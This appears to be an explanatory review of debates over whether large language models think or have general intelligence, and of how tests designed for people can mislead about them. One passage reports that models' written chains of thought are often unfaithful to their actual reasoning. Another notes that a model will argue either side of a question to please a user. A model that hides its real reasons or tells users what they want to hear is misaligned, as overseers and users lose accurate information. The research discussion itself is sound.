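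Their main argument is that AI should be judged by the same standards as people. No person knows everything or is good at every kind of task, so this shouldn't be required of an AI. People infer that others understand from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and the evidence adds up although no single test is decisive. They conclude that "the same applies to artificial systems", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes the article at length.

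According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, the article sorts the evidence into tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The article claims that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.

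The evidence at the Turing-test tier includes GPT-4.5's result in the imitation game, where judges picked it over a real person as the human 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the program could keep up an ordinary conversation for five minutes while playing a part, but weak evidence about whether it could do PhD-level chemistry.

One of the ten objections that Chen and colleagues answer is that LLMs make things up. They reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them with confidence. This shows that an intelligent system can make mistakes, but a commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their own answers are unreliable, while an LLM's errors are harder to predict. Researchers can test this in both people and models. If either gives 80% confidence to each of 50 answers, about 40 should be right.

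Another objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while LLMs need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. This reply works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but Chollet would reject it because he defines intelligence as efficient learning.

They accept that LLMs don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Will Conner, another commenter, found this reply hasty. The worry is that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly, and the oracle example assumes without argument that it needn't. AI coding agents weaken the objection somewhat, since they set themselves smaller goals while working on a task, though a person still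 usually chooses the task.

Other critics object to the question itself. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the article for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a loaded term. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted at Daily Nous that Turing's 1950 paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title, so it is unclear what Turing would have said about *general* intelligence. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "AI" names any coherent set of technologies, since people use it for chess programs, protein-structure predictors, translation software and face matching alike. That is a good reason to ask about a particular model instead of about "AI", but it does not settle whether that model thinks in a sense comparable to people.

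### A proof nobody had written down

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed a limit on how fast that number can grow as you add dots, and the model showed that some arrangements exceed it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that the model solved the problem in one shot. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), recorded at the mathematicians' congress that July, describes AI systems producing proofs, finding connections between distant fields and sometimes solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

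Nobody had written down this answer before, so the LLM's success can't be explained in the usual way, by saying that the answer was in its training data. The result also goes well beyond olympiad problems, which have known solutions. The expert tier therefore looks secure, and the superhuman tier now has at least one example.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is often sceptical of claims about AI, accepts that the result was creative. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Steven Strogatz told her that the proof joined two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell replied that bringing two unexpected things together and making them work counts as creativity. But the proof reminded her of an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat, which combined mathematical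 ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. She wondered how the new model had worked out that it was on the right path.

The main difference between the two programs is how the good ideas were separated from the bad ones. Lenat's program left this to a person, but OpenAI's model delivered a finished proof, so something in its own processing must have done the sorting, which mathematicians do by thinking.

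It is less clear how far the result carries over to other work. In an interview with Strogatz about five years earlier, Mitchell had described a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to start again if someone moved the paddle up by a few pixels. She now says LLMs have changed that picture because developers train them on nearly everything, so it is hard to say what "transfer to a new field" means for them. She also warns against judging a job by its tasks. Around 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists. Programs later beat doctors on tests of reading scans, but there is now a shortage of radiologists, whose work includes much besides reading scans.

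### Is only one of them a black box?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In Vannacci's view, only the human mind is a black box. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon, and the concept of intelligence comes from it, so nobody needs a rival explanation of why people behave intelligently. LLMs, however, were designed by engineers, and their known operating principle is the statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or a piece of one). Vannacci thinks this principle explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. On this view, establishing that a machine has general intelligence would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully account for.

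"Token prediction" describes what training rewards. Developers use the same principle to build a small model that can't add and a large one that can, so the principle doesn't explain why the large one succeeds. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful".

Vannacci's standard also becomes harder to meet the more people know. If neuroscientists fully explained how the brain produces speech, human conversation would, by the same standard, stop being evidence of intelligence. Vannacci could reply that people are exempt because the concept of intelligence came from them, but the standard would then apply only to machines, and the distinction would rest entirely on being human.

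The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the argument in the comments at Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fake fruit. Similarly, knowing whether a person produced some words unaided or engineers built a machine to produce such words is relevant evidence about whether thought lay behind them. Maudlin says that taking this into account is good reasoning, not bias.

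The ratio that makes a chess win weak evidence about a computer is only half of the calculation. The other half is the odds that someone starts with:

odds after = odds before × P(behaviour, if it thinks) / P(behaviour, if it doesn't)

Suppose you start at 1 to 10 that an LLM thinks. If its behaviour is twice as likely from a system that thinks as from one that doesn't, the odds rise to 1 to 5, which still favours no. For another person, you would start with odds so high that the same conversation hardly matters. Maudlin is therefore right that the same behaviour can justify different conclusions. But if the behaviour is fifty times as likely from a system that thinks, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour. A person's origins affect where you start, and good enough evidence can overcome a bad start. (These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about what "thinks" covers.)

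Maudlin denies that output alone could ever be enough to establish thought, and takes up Ned Block's example of a lookup table of stored replies. The example shows that good replies don't logically guarantee thought, but no real machine could work this way. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, the table would need 10³⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that replies sensibly to new messages must therefore work out most of its replies somehow.

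Maudlin knows that the table couldn't exist but says its size is irrelevant. He adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

### Adding numbers the wrong way

Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite mistake mechanistic chauvinism. It means assuming that an LLM lacks an ability just because it uses a substantially different method from people, even when it does the task as well as they do. They sum up the attitude as "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds".

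Millière and Rathkopf use addition as an example. One program has a table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, which takes a million entries. The table has no entry for 1,000 + 1, so the program can't really add. Another program has learned a general method that gives the right answer for numbers it has not encountered before, but the method is unlike the one children learn at school. They say this second program can add, because they think competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, not on whether it resembles a human one.

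Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small neural network that had learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, so 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. The network turned each number into an angle and added the angles by rotating around a circle. Nobody teaches children to add this way, but it works for pairs of numbers that the network never saw in training.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against building the answer into the definition. If "thinking" means something that neurons do, then LLMs can't think, and no experiment could show otherwise. They prefer to compare systems by the steps they carry out rather than by what they are made of. This approach excludes only scepticism that no finding could change, so sceptics can still argue that an LLM's steps are narrow or fragile.

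### When the method does matter

By Millière and Rathkopf's own standard, a system's method matters whenever it affects what the system will do in a new case. ARC-style puzzles illustrate this well. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on 480 easy puzzles, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". It asked the models for the rule behind each puzzle as well as the answer.

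OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the answers right, slightly more than the 73% people got in an earlier study. But for about 27% of o3's correct answers, the rule it gave was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as code numbers, and its rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest.

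Claude's rule of picking the second smallest number can give the right answer. In the row 2, 5, 8, the middle number is also the second smallest. If the row is rearranged as 5, 2, 8, the middle number is 2, but the rule still gives 5. Someone who saw only the score would expect the model to answer correctly for the rearranged row, but it wouldn't if it followed its stated rule. The team tested whether the models followed their stated rules and found that their answers matched the rules more than 90% of the time.

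The gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. The people saw coloured pictures, while the models saw grids of numbers, which encourage numerical tricks. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same tricks if given only the grids. The team also couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of the people's correct answers. If all of those rules had been bad, the human figure would have been about 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could still be well below the reported 20 points. The team tested models from 2025 and no newer ones.

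An AI system's strange method is less worrying when people can check the result independently. Mitchell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It relies on complicated statistical associations that nobody understands, and biologists use it because the predictions work. Mathematicians can likewise check a proof line by line without knowing how a model found it. When there is no such check, as with much everyday advice, people have to trust that the model is right for reasons that will also hold in other cases.

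Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. It reads like someone working through a problem, but it does not necessarily show the model's reasons. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance result "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had instead published a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another AI model.

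Even a complete chain of thought might not show whether a model thinks as people do. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of meaningless dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In a 2025 study of openly available models, between 30% and 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words barely matter. He thinks the models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

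Kambhampati's theory explains the dots well but has more difficulty explaining the unit distance result, because no proof existed to retrieve, even approximately. He could say that the model combined pieces of other proofs, but mathematicians often do that too, and it is unclear at what point combining them skilfully becomes reasoning. Many of the critical findings also come from small, openly available models, and Bubeck says that one well-known set of failures no longer occurs in models from GPT-5.5 onwards.

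People are not very good at reporting their own thinking either. Janna Levin, a physicist who co-hosts the Quanta podcast with Strogatz, remarked that she couldn't say how she was constructing the sentence she was speaking. So a model may have reasoned even if its chain of thought is unfaithful. But because a chain of thought can be unfaithful, a readable one is weak evidence that the model reasons as people do.

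*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that people and reasoning models match in how much effort they spend when inferring the best explanation for some facts. The paper takes this as evidence of shared limits on computation but warns that it doesn't make the two equivalent. That caution is sensible, because a hard problem may take any solver longer. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) holds that LLMs generate hypotheses by matching patterns in human writing, and that people must check them because the models can't. That description may fit a weak model, but it doesn't fit one that produces a correct proof on its own.

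Mitchell's position in August 2026 was that AI is an "alien" kind of intelligence that learns and reasons differently from people. She doesn't think real understanding is a single thing, and mentioned a philosopher who had counted 25 types of understanding. A model can write a beautiful short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it, so it understands in one respect but not another. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of a 2025 talk, she is baffled that so few AI researchers are curious about how their models get their scores. She hopes that mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal workings much as neuroscience examines a brain, will eventually provide an answer.

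### "It's just a next-token predictor"

Many people believe that LLMs can't think because they learn by guessing the next token in a text, and so are *just* next-token predictors. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) uses the name "Justaism" for arguments that dismiss LLMs as "just" something simple without saying what ability is missing.

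They reply that people are "just next-child producers". Evolution favoured whatever led to surviving descendants, and this simple criterion produced creatures that write symphonies. Similarly, a simple training goal need not produce a simple system. If a text contains "48 + 57 =" and a model has never seen this sum, it can best predict what follows by adding. People's writing also reflects their aims, so a model that tracks those aims will predict their next words better.

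The word "just" is also out of date, because later stages of training reward answers that people rate highly or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical solution is correct. Hussain and colleagues concede that training on prediction still used most of the data and computing power when they were writing.

Evolution is an imperfect comparison for training a language model. The surroundings our ancestors lived in may have been richer than any collection of online text, and our ancestors also had to compete for food and mates. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to thought, but not whether predicting text did. Training a model to predict text also affects the mistakes it makes. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unusual string of words than on an equivalent task with a more common answer. She likens this to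 biases that people have kept from early evolution. Knowing how a system was trained therefore helps us guess where it will fail, but it can't establish in advance that the system has no thoughts.

Hussain and colleagues respond briefly to the objection that an LLM is "just a machine". Defining thinking as something only humans do would rule out LLMs, but it would also rule out chimpanzees. They consider the definition unproductive, since biologists learned a great deal by extending words such as "emotion" to animals. A milder sceptic might only want a high standard of evidence, because people see minds in very simple chatbots. Hussain and colleagues agree that this is a risk, but add that people can also underrate machines, often preferring a human adviser to a program that does at least as well. The paper makes no positive case that LLMs think.

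### What do a model's words mean?

Another doubt is whether an LLM's words are about anything. In John Searle's classic Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The replies are excellent, but the person understands none of them. Similarly, someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would keep going from one unknown word to another. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.

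Chen and colleagues respond to a related objection, that LLMs have no model of the world, by saying that having one takes only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. As Ali Hasan noted at Daily Nous, this conflicts with Searle's Chinese room argument, since the room could answer such questions too, and Chen and colleagues don't address the conflict. Their definition may be adequate for the question about results, but Searle was asking about more than results.

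In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) look outside an AI system for what gives its outputs meaning. In their example, a bank refuses a woman called Lucie a mortgage because an AI system, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. They ask what makes that number mean that she is a poor credit risk. The bank can show her the network, with its ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, but the arithmetic alone does not show that the score is about credit. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to rate people's political views. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human credit assessors, so a natural suggestion is that this history gives the number its meaning.

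The suggestion is a form of externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In Saul Kripke's account, a name is given to a person at something like a baptism, and later speakers pass it on, each meaning to use it as the last one did. This is why people today can talk about Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. Cappelen and Dever claim that externalist theories are anthropocentric because philosophers developed them for human speakers. If a theory requires speakers to have intentions like ours, an AI system may not count as meaning anything by its words for that reason alone. They propose keeping the general idea that a suitable history connects a word to a thing, and dropping the details specific to humans.

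Cappelen and Dever's approach is a sensible way to handle a theory developed from one example, and it weakens the dictionary argument. An LLM has a long causal connection to the world through the people who wrote its training text, just as a modern reader is connected to Aristotle. But the approach requires little of a system for its output to have meaning. SmartCredit's score of 550 can mean "poor risk" even though SmartCredit doesn't know what a mortgage is. Cappelen and Dever say that their book isn't about consciousness or whether machines can have real minds. Their theory helps with the question of what a system's output means, which is easier than whether the system understands it.

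### Bodies and shared lives

Some philosophers think this approach leaves out the living creature. Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence consists of coping skilfully with a world one is already in, and that AI researchers went wrong by treating it as rule-following or pattern recognition. Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. They say people would consider a brain in a vat intelligent, or an alien who communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.

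Chen and colleagues' reply to the claim that intelligence needs a body is weak in places. Conner points out that people who make this claim don't say the body must be human, and many of them are happy to call molluscs intelligent. Hawking's case shows at most that someone who already thinks can carry on without much movement, since he had a body all his life and was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, yet call it anthropocentric when critics include the tasks humans do with their bodies.

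A separate question is whether a system needs a body to *become* intelligent. Mitchell cites George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez's view that mathematical ideas grow out of bodily experience through metaphor. If that is right, it is surprising that a program without a body could make a discovery about distances between points. But the program learned its mathematics from people with bodies, so it may have acquired the products of their experience indirectly. That would be enough for it to produce mathematical results, and perhaps to share some of the process by which people reach them.

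Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, which he called language games. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) builds on this to argue that talk of general intelligence in LLMs is a category mistake. When a person says something, others can challenge it, ask for reasons and hold the speaker responsible. Nobody can do this to an LLM in the full sense. If a lawyer's court filing cites a case that a chatbot invented, the court blames the lawyer. Fenoglio concludes that all the standards of correctness and responsibility stay on the human side, however capable the models become.

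Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could prove that language models think, because on this view thinking depends on a system's position among people, not on what it can do. The argument is useful for deciding who is to blame when an AI system causes harm, but less convincing as an argument about thinking. Nobody asks a crow for its reasons or holds it to its commitments, yet researchers can still find out whether it plans. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position. If a change in the law could do so without changing the model, then thinking can't consist of having that position.

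The remaining question is whether LLMs have a point of view. A person who thinks that a bridge is unsafe will avoid driving over it and feel foolish if it turns out to be sound. An LLM will argue that the bridge is unsafe and then, in a new conversation, argue that it is fine, if that is what the user wants. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to patients with neurological damage, such as people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't recall earlier conversations but may still be generally intelligent. The comparison addresses LLMs' forgetting between conversations, but a patient with amnesia still has a point of view at every moment, and the doubt about LLMs is whether they ever have one.

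Hussain and colleagues mention David Chalmers's 2023 argument that the LLMs of the time probably weren't conscious, and they see no conflict between that and crediting the models with some kind of cognition. This seems reasonable, since much human problem solving also happens without awareness. Asking the models whether they are conscious won't help much, because their training text is full of people describing what it is like to think, and a model with no experience would have learned to produce the same descriptions.

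## When does a test designed for people mislead about a language model?

Asking a model about itself settles little, so researchers mostly test it, and many of the tests were first designed for people. A model may fail such a test although it has the ability, as the Zambian children did when they had to copy patterns in pencil, or pass without the ability, as the horse Hans did with arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf point out that psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance to explain both kinds of misleading result in people, while researchers who study LLMs use it almost entirely to explain away successes.

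They call the neglected mistake auxiliary oversight. Someone who makes it assumes that a model's failure on a test of some ability always means that the model lacks the ability. Often it does mean that. But an auxiliary factor can also cause the failure, and they describe three kinds that affect LLMs:

- Task demands: the test also requires something that is no part of the ability, such as answering in an unfamiliar format.
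- Limits on computation: the tester doesn't let the model do enough calculation before it answers.
- Interference: one process inside the model disrupts another that would have produced the right answer.

Limits on computation matter because a standard LLM does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If the tester demands the answer at once, the model has to do all the work before the first token. If it may write out intermediate steps, each extra token adds another round of calculation. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation as often as the tester chooses. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds, with the same question and no retraining, it switched to "glow sticks".

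Interference is harder to detect from outside. The small network that learned clock arithmetic by turning numbers into angles had also memorised the answers to its training sums. Even after it had developed the general method, the memorised answers kept interfering with its answers to new sums until further training removed them. Anyone who looked only at its test scores during that period would have concluded that it had no general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues found the method by examining the network's internal workings.

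### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" has to match "man" and "are" has to match "keys". Many linguists consider the ability to nest one clause inside another a hallmark of human language. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2, an early LLM. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb.

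When the inner noun and verb were next to each other ("the man holds"), the models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb. The researchers then inserted three words between them, as in "the man near the cabinets holds". When the inner noun was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, the models chose the wrong verb more than half the time. The human results used for comparison came from an earlier experiment in Italian, in which people also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance.

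Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback before they started, while the models had received no preparation. He tested two sizes of a later model, Chinchilla, with two example sentences before each test sentence, which was still less preparation than the people had received. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that the smaller model then did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger one beat people on almost all of them, and both improved further with eight examples.

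Both of Lampinen's models were several times larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two papers doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the examples. The eight examples could also have taught the models the grammar instead of just explaining the task. But the people had training too, and once both people and models had some preparation, people did no better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that people may need some practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

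More recent models do far better than people on such sentences, but now the comparison is unfair to the people. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, used sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" and asked who the student liked. On these doubly nested sentences, people were right 32.3% of the time and GPT-5 98%. The people saw one word at a time, for half a second each, and had five seconds to answer, while the model had the whole sentence available throughout. Concluding from these results that people can't understand nested sentences would be auxiliary oversight.

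GPT-5 did worse on garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", the chef seems at first to have done the hiring. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on four kinds of these sentences at low reasoning effort, and its score on each kind rose by between 29 and 55 percentage points at high effort. Someone who had tested only the low setting would have mistaken a limit on computation for a gap in the model's knowledge of grammar.

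A model can also answer questions about nested sentences without following their grammar, by guessing from what usually happens. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, controlled for this by matching plausible sentences with structurally identical but odd ones, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". At six levels of nesting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 80.9% of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 43.0% for odd ones. With extended reasoning, it scored 94.6% and 91.9%. So it relied on plausibility when it answered immediately, but could mostly follow the grammar when it reasoned first.

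### Scrambled alphabets

Researchers have argued repeatedly about whether language models can reason by analogy. Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles as miniature analogies, such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a new set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 got more of them right than the students did, and both tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle. It also beat students at a new task, filling in the missing entry in a grid of digits. The team concluded that LLMs had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

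The ordinary alphabet appears often in training text, so GPT-3 might have been relying on familiar sequences. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore gave solvers made-up alphabets, created by moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. For example, in an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r, replacing the last letter of f z t n with the next one gives f z t j, because j follows n.

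On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse when the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. When a puzzle added a complication, such as a reversed sequence, both people and models did badly (35.8% for people and 27.1% for GPT-4).

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also required counting. To find the letter that follows n, the solver has to locate n in an unfamiliar list, and the LLMs of the time were bad at keeping track of positions. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it did about as well as people. It used the code only to look up the positions of letters, and worked out the rule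 without it.

However, they had changed two things at once. They told the plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code could also reason at length first. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could solve the puzzles with both changes, but not whether it had failed without them because it had trouble counting or because it had no room to reason. Lewis and Mitchell had also asked their models which letter came before or after a given one in each made-up alphabet, and the models mostly got this right. That weakens the counting explanation, although a model that can find the next letter when asked may still miscount when it has to do several things in one answer.

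Lewis and Mitchell also report a result that counting through an alphabet can't explain. They moved the blank in the grids of digits from the bottom right corner to a random position. People scored 71.5% on the original grids and 77.1% on the new ones, while GPT-4 fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions, so it had not misread the layout. Perhaps a blank at the end lets LLMs solve the puzzle by continuing a text, which is what they are trained to do.

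By 2026 the strongest models had little trouble with scrambled alphabets. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models the puzzles from Webb and colleagues' reply. In half of them the relevant letters were next to each other in the scrambled alphabet, and in the other half they were two places apart:

| Model | Next to each other | Two places apart |
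|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the earlier study scored 51.5% on the harder half, so four of the five models beat them. People trying hard would probably score higher, since these participants earned $3 for a session of up to ten minutes and had seen one worked example. The puzzles, with this scrambled alphabet, have also been online for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Still, GPT-5.4's scores make it hard to argue that LLMs as a class can't do these puzzles.

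### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

The usual way to find out whether people recognise a grammatical sentence is to ask them. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, as Millière and Rathkopf describe, compared two ways of testing this in LLMs. They either showed the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better, or checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking it anything. The two methods gave different results, and comparing probabilities often gave better ones. Some small models evidently tracked the agreement between noun and verb but failed to answer a question about it. Psychologists had a similar reason for measuring how long babies look at things instead of waiting for them to search.

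This works neatly when two sentences differ by one word. Otherwise raw probabilities mislead, because a long sentence or one with rare words gets a low probability even if its grammar is perfect. Lappin describes a correction that Jey Han Lau and colleagues used in 2017:

score = (log P(S) − log U(S)) / |S|

P(S) is the probability the model gives to the sentence, U(S) is the probability the sentence would have if only word frequency counted, and |S| is the sentence's length.

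For newer models, asking can work better than reading probabilities. Lappin reports a 2026 experiment that compared models' ratings of how natural sentences sounded with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model ranked the sentences exactly as people did. When asked directly, GPT-4o reached 0.89, and two small open models reached 0.88 and 0.84. The open models' probabilities, adjusted in a similar way, gave 0.72 to 0.79. Llava-1.5, which had not been trained to follow instructions, reached only 0.39 when asked but did as well as the others on probabilities. So whether a question format interferes with a test depends on the model, and developers can remove the problem by training.

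### Numbers in pieces

People read a number digit by digit, but many LLMs don't, because a program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which can each contain several digits. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) notes that developers usually choose tokens that look natural to people, and that this makes models sensitive to spelling mistakes.

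Tokenisation can also cause mistakes in arithmetic. Some tokenisers cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In 1234 + 56789, the model then receives 123 and 4 for the first number, and 567 and 89 for the second. The groups don't line up, because 4 covers only the units while 89 covers the tens and units. To produce 580, the first group of the answer 58023, the model has to add the 12 from 123 to 567, and then add 1 carried over from the remaining digits. A child who writes the numbers in columns doesn't have this problem, because the digits are already lined up by place value.

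Splitting 1234 and 56789 into groups of three digits from the right would give 1 and 234, and 56 and 789. The groups then line up, so 234 + 789 makes 1023, which leaves 023 as the last group, and 1 + 56 plus the carried 1 makes 58. Typing the numbers with commas, as in 1,234 + 56,789, often produces this split. If the model then makes far fewer mistakes, the original splitting had caused many of them, because the sum is the same. Models that can write out the digits separately or use a calculator can avoid the problem, so it mostly affects answers that a model gives immediately.

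Tokenisation can't explain every mistake, though. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on arithmetic in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 27 + 62 makes 100. The tokeniser splits these numbers exactly as it splits ordinary ones, so it is the wrong auxiliary factor to blame when a model fails at base 9. The models did better than chance on most of the paper's altered tasks, but the paper concludes that their skill depended partly on habits that suited only the ordinary versions.

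### Right answers for the wrong reason

A test can also give a model too much credit, often because of how the questions are worded. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained very simple programs to predict the right answers on 19 multiple-choice tests used on LLMs. Most of the programs only counted words and pairs of words in the questions. They can't reason, but they did well above chance on several tests. On some tests, some LLMs did better on the questions that the simple programs got right, which would make sense if the LLMs relied on the same cues. The pattern was not consistent, and the researchers call their findings inconclusive.

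The study by Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gives more direct evidence that models can reach right answers for the wrong reasons. On puzzles from ConceptARC, an ARC-style set, the models stated the intended rule for only about 70% of their right answers, compared with about 90% for people.

Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a puzzle about whether things were horizontal or vertical. Nearly all the human participants gave a rule in those terms, and Claude gave a similar one. OpenAI's o3 ignored direction and gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. Google's Gemini found a rule about the numbers representing the colours, which fitted the examples but led to a wrong grid. A marker who saw only the grids would have given o3 a point, although neither o3 nor Gemini had found the idea the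 puzzle was meant to test.

The same study also contains failures that hid an ability. The models did badly when they were given the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, but in some cases they stated the intended rule and then failed to carry it out because they had misjudged something like the size of the grid. The score counts these visual errors as failures of abstract reasoning.

Models newer than those in that study have the same problem. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the subject searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 in one comparison when it was given only pictures, and 0.989 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

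People have the opposite difficulty on the matrix puzzles. They scored about 81% on the picture version and about 43% on a text version, though the text figure comes from only nine people. Giving everyone the same version therefore puts people at a disadvantage if it is text and models at a disadvantage if it is pictures. The answer format also affects models' scores. When the models chose from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0% and GPT-5 scored 54.0%. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 rose to 60.5% and Claude fell to 38.5%.

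### How to check an excuse

Suppose a model fails a test and someone blames an auxiliary factor. These disputes suggest a way to check:

1. Say what the factor is, and why it isn't part of the ability.
2. Test the factor by itself.
3. Remove the factor and change nothing else. Do the same in a version of the test that the factor should hardly affect, and compare the gains.
4. Give people the equivalent help.
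5. Look at the kinds of mistake the model makes, and inside the model if possible.

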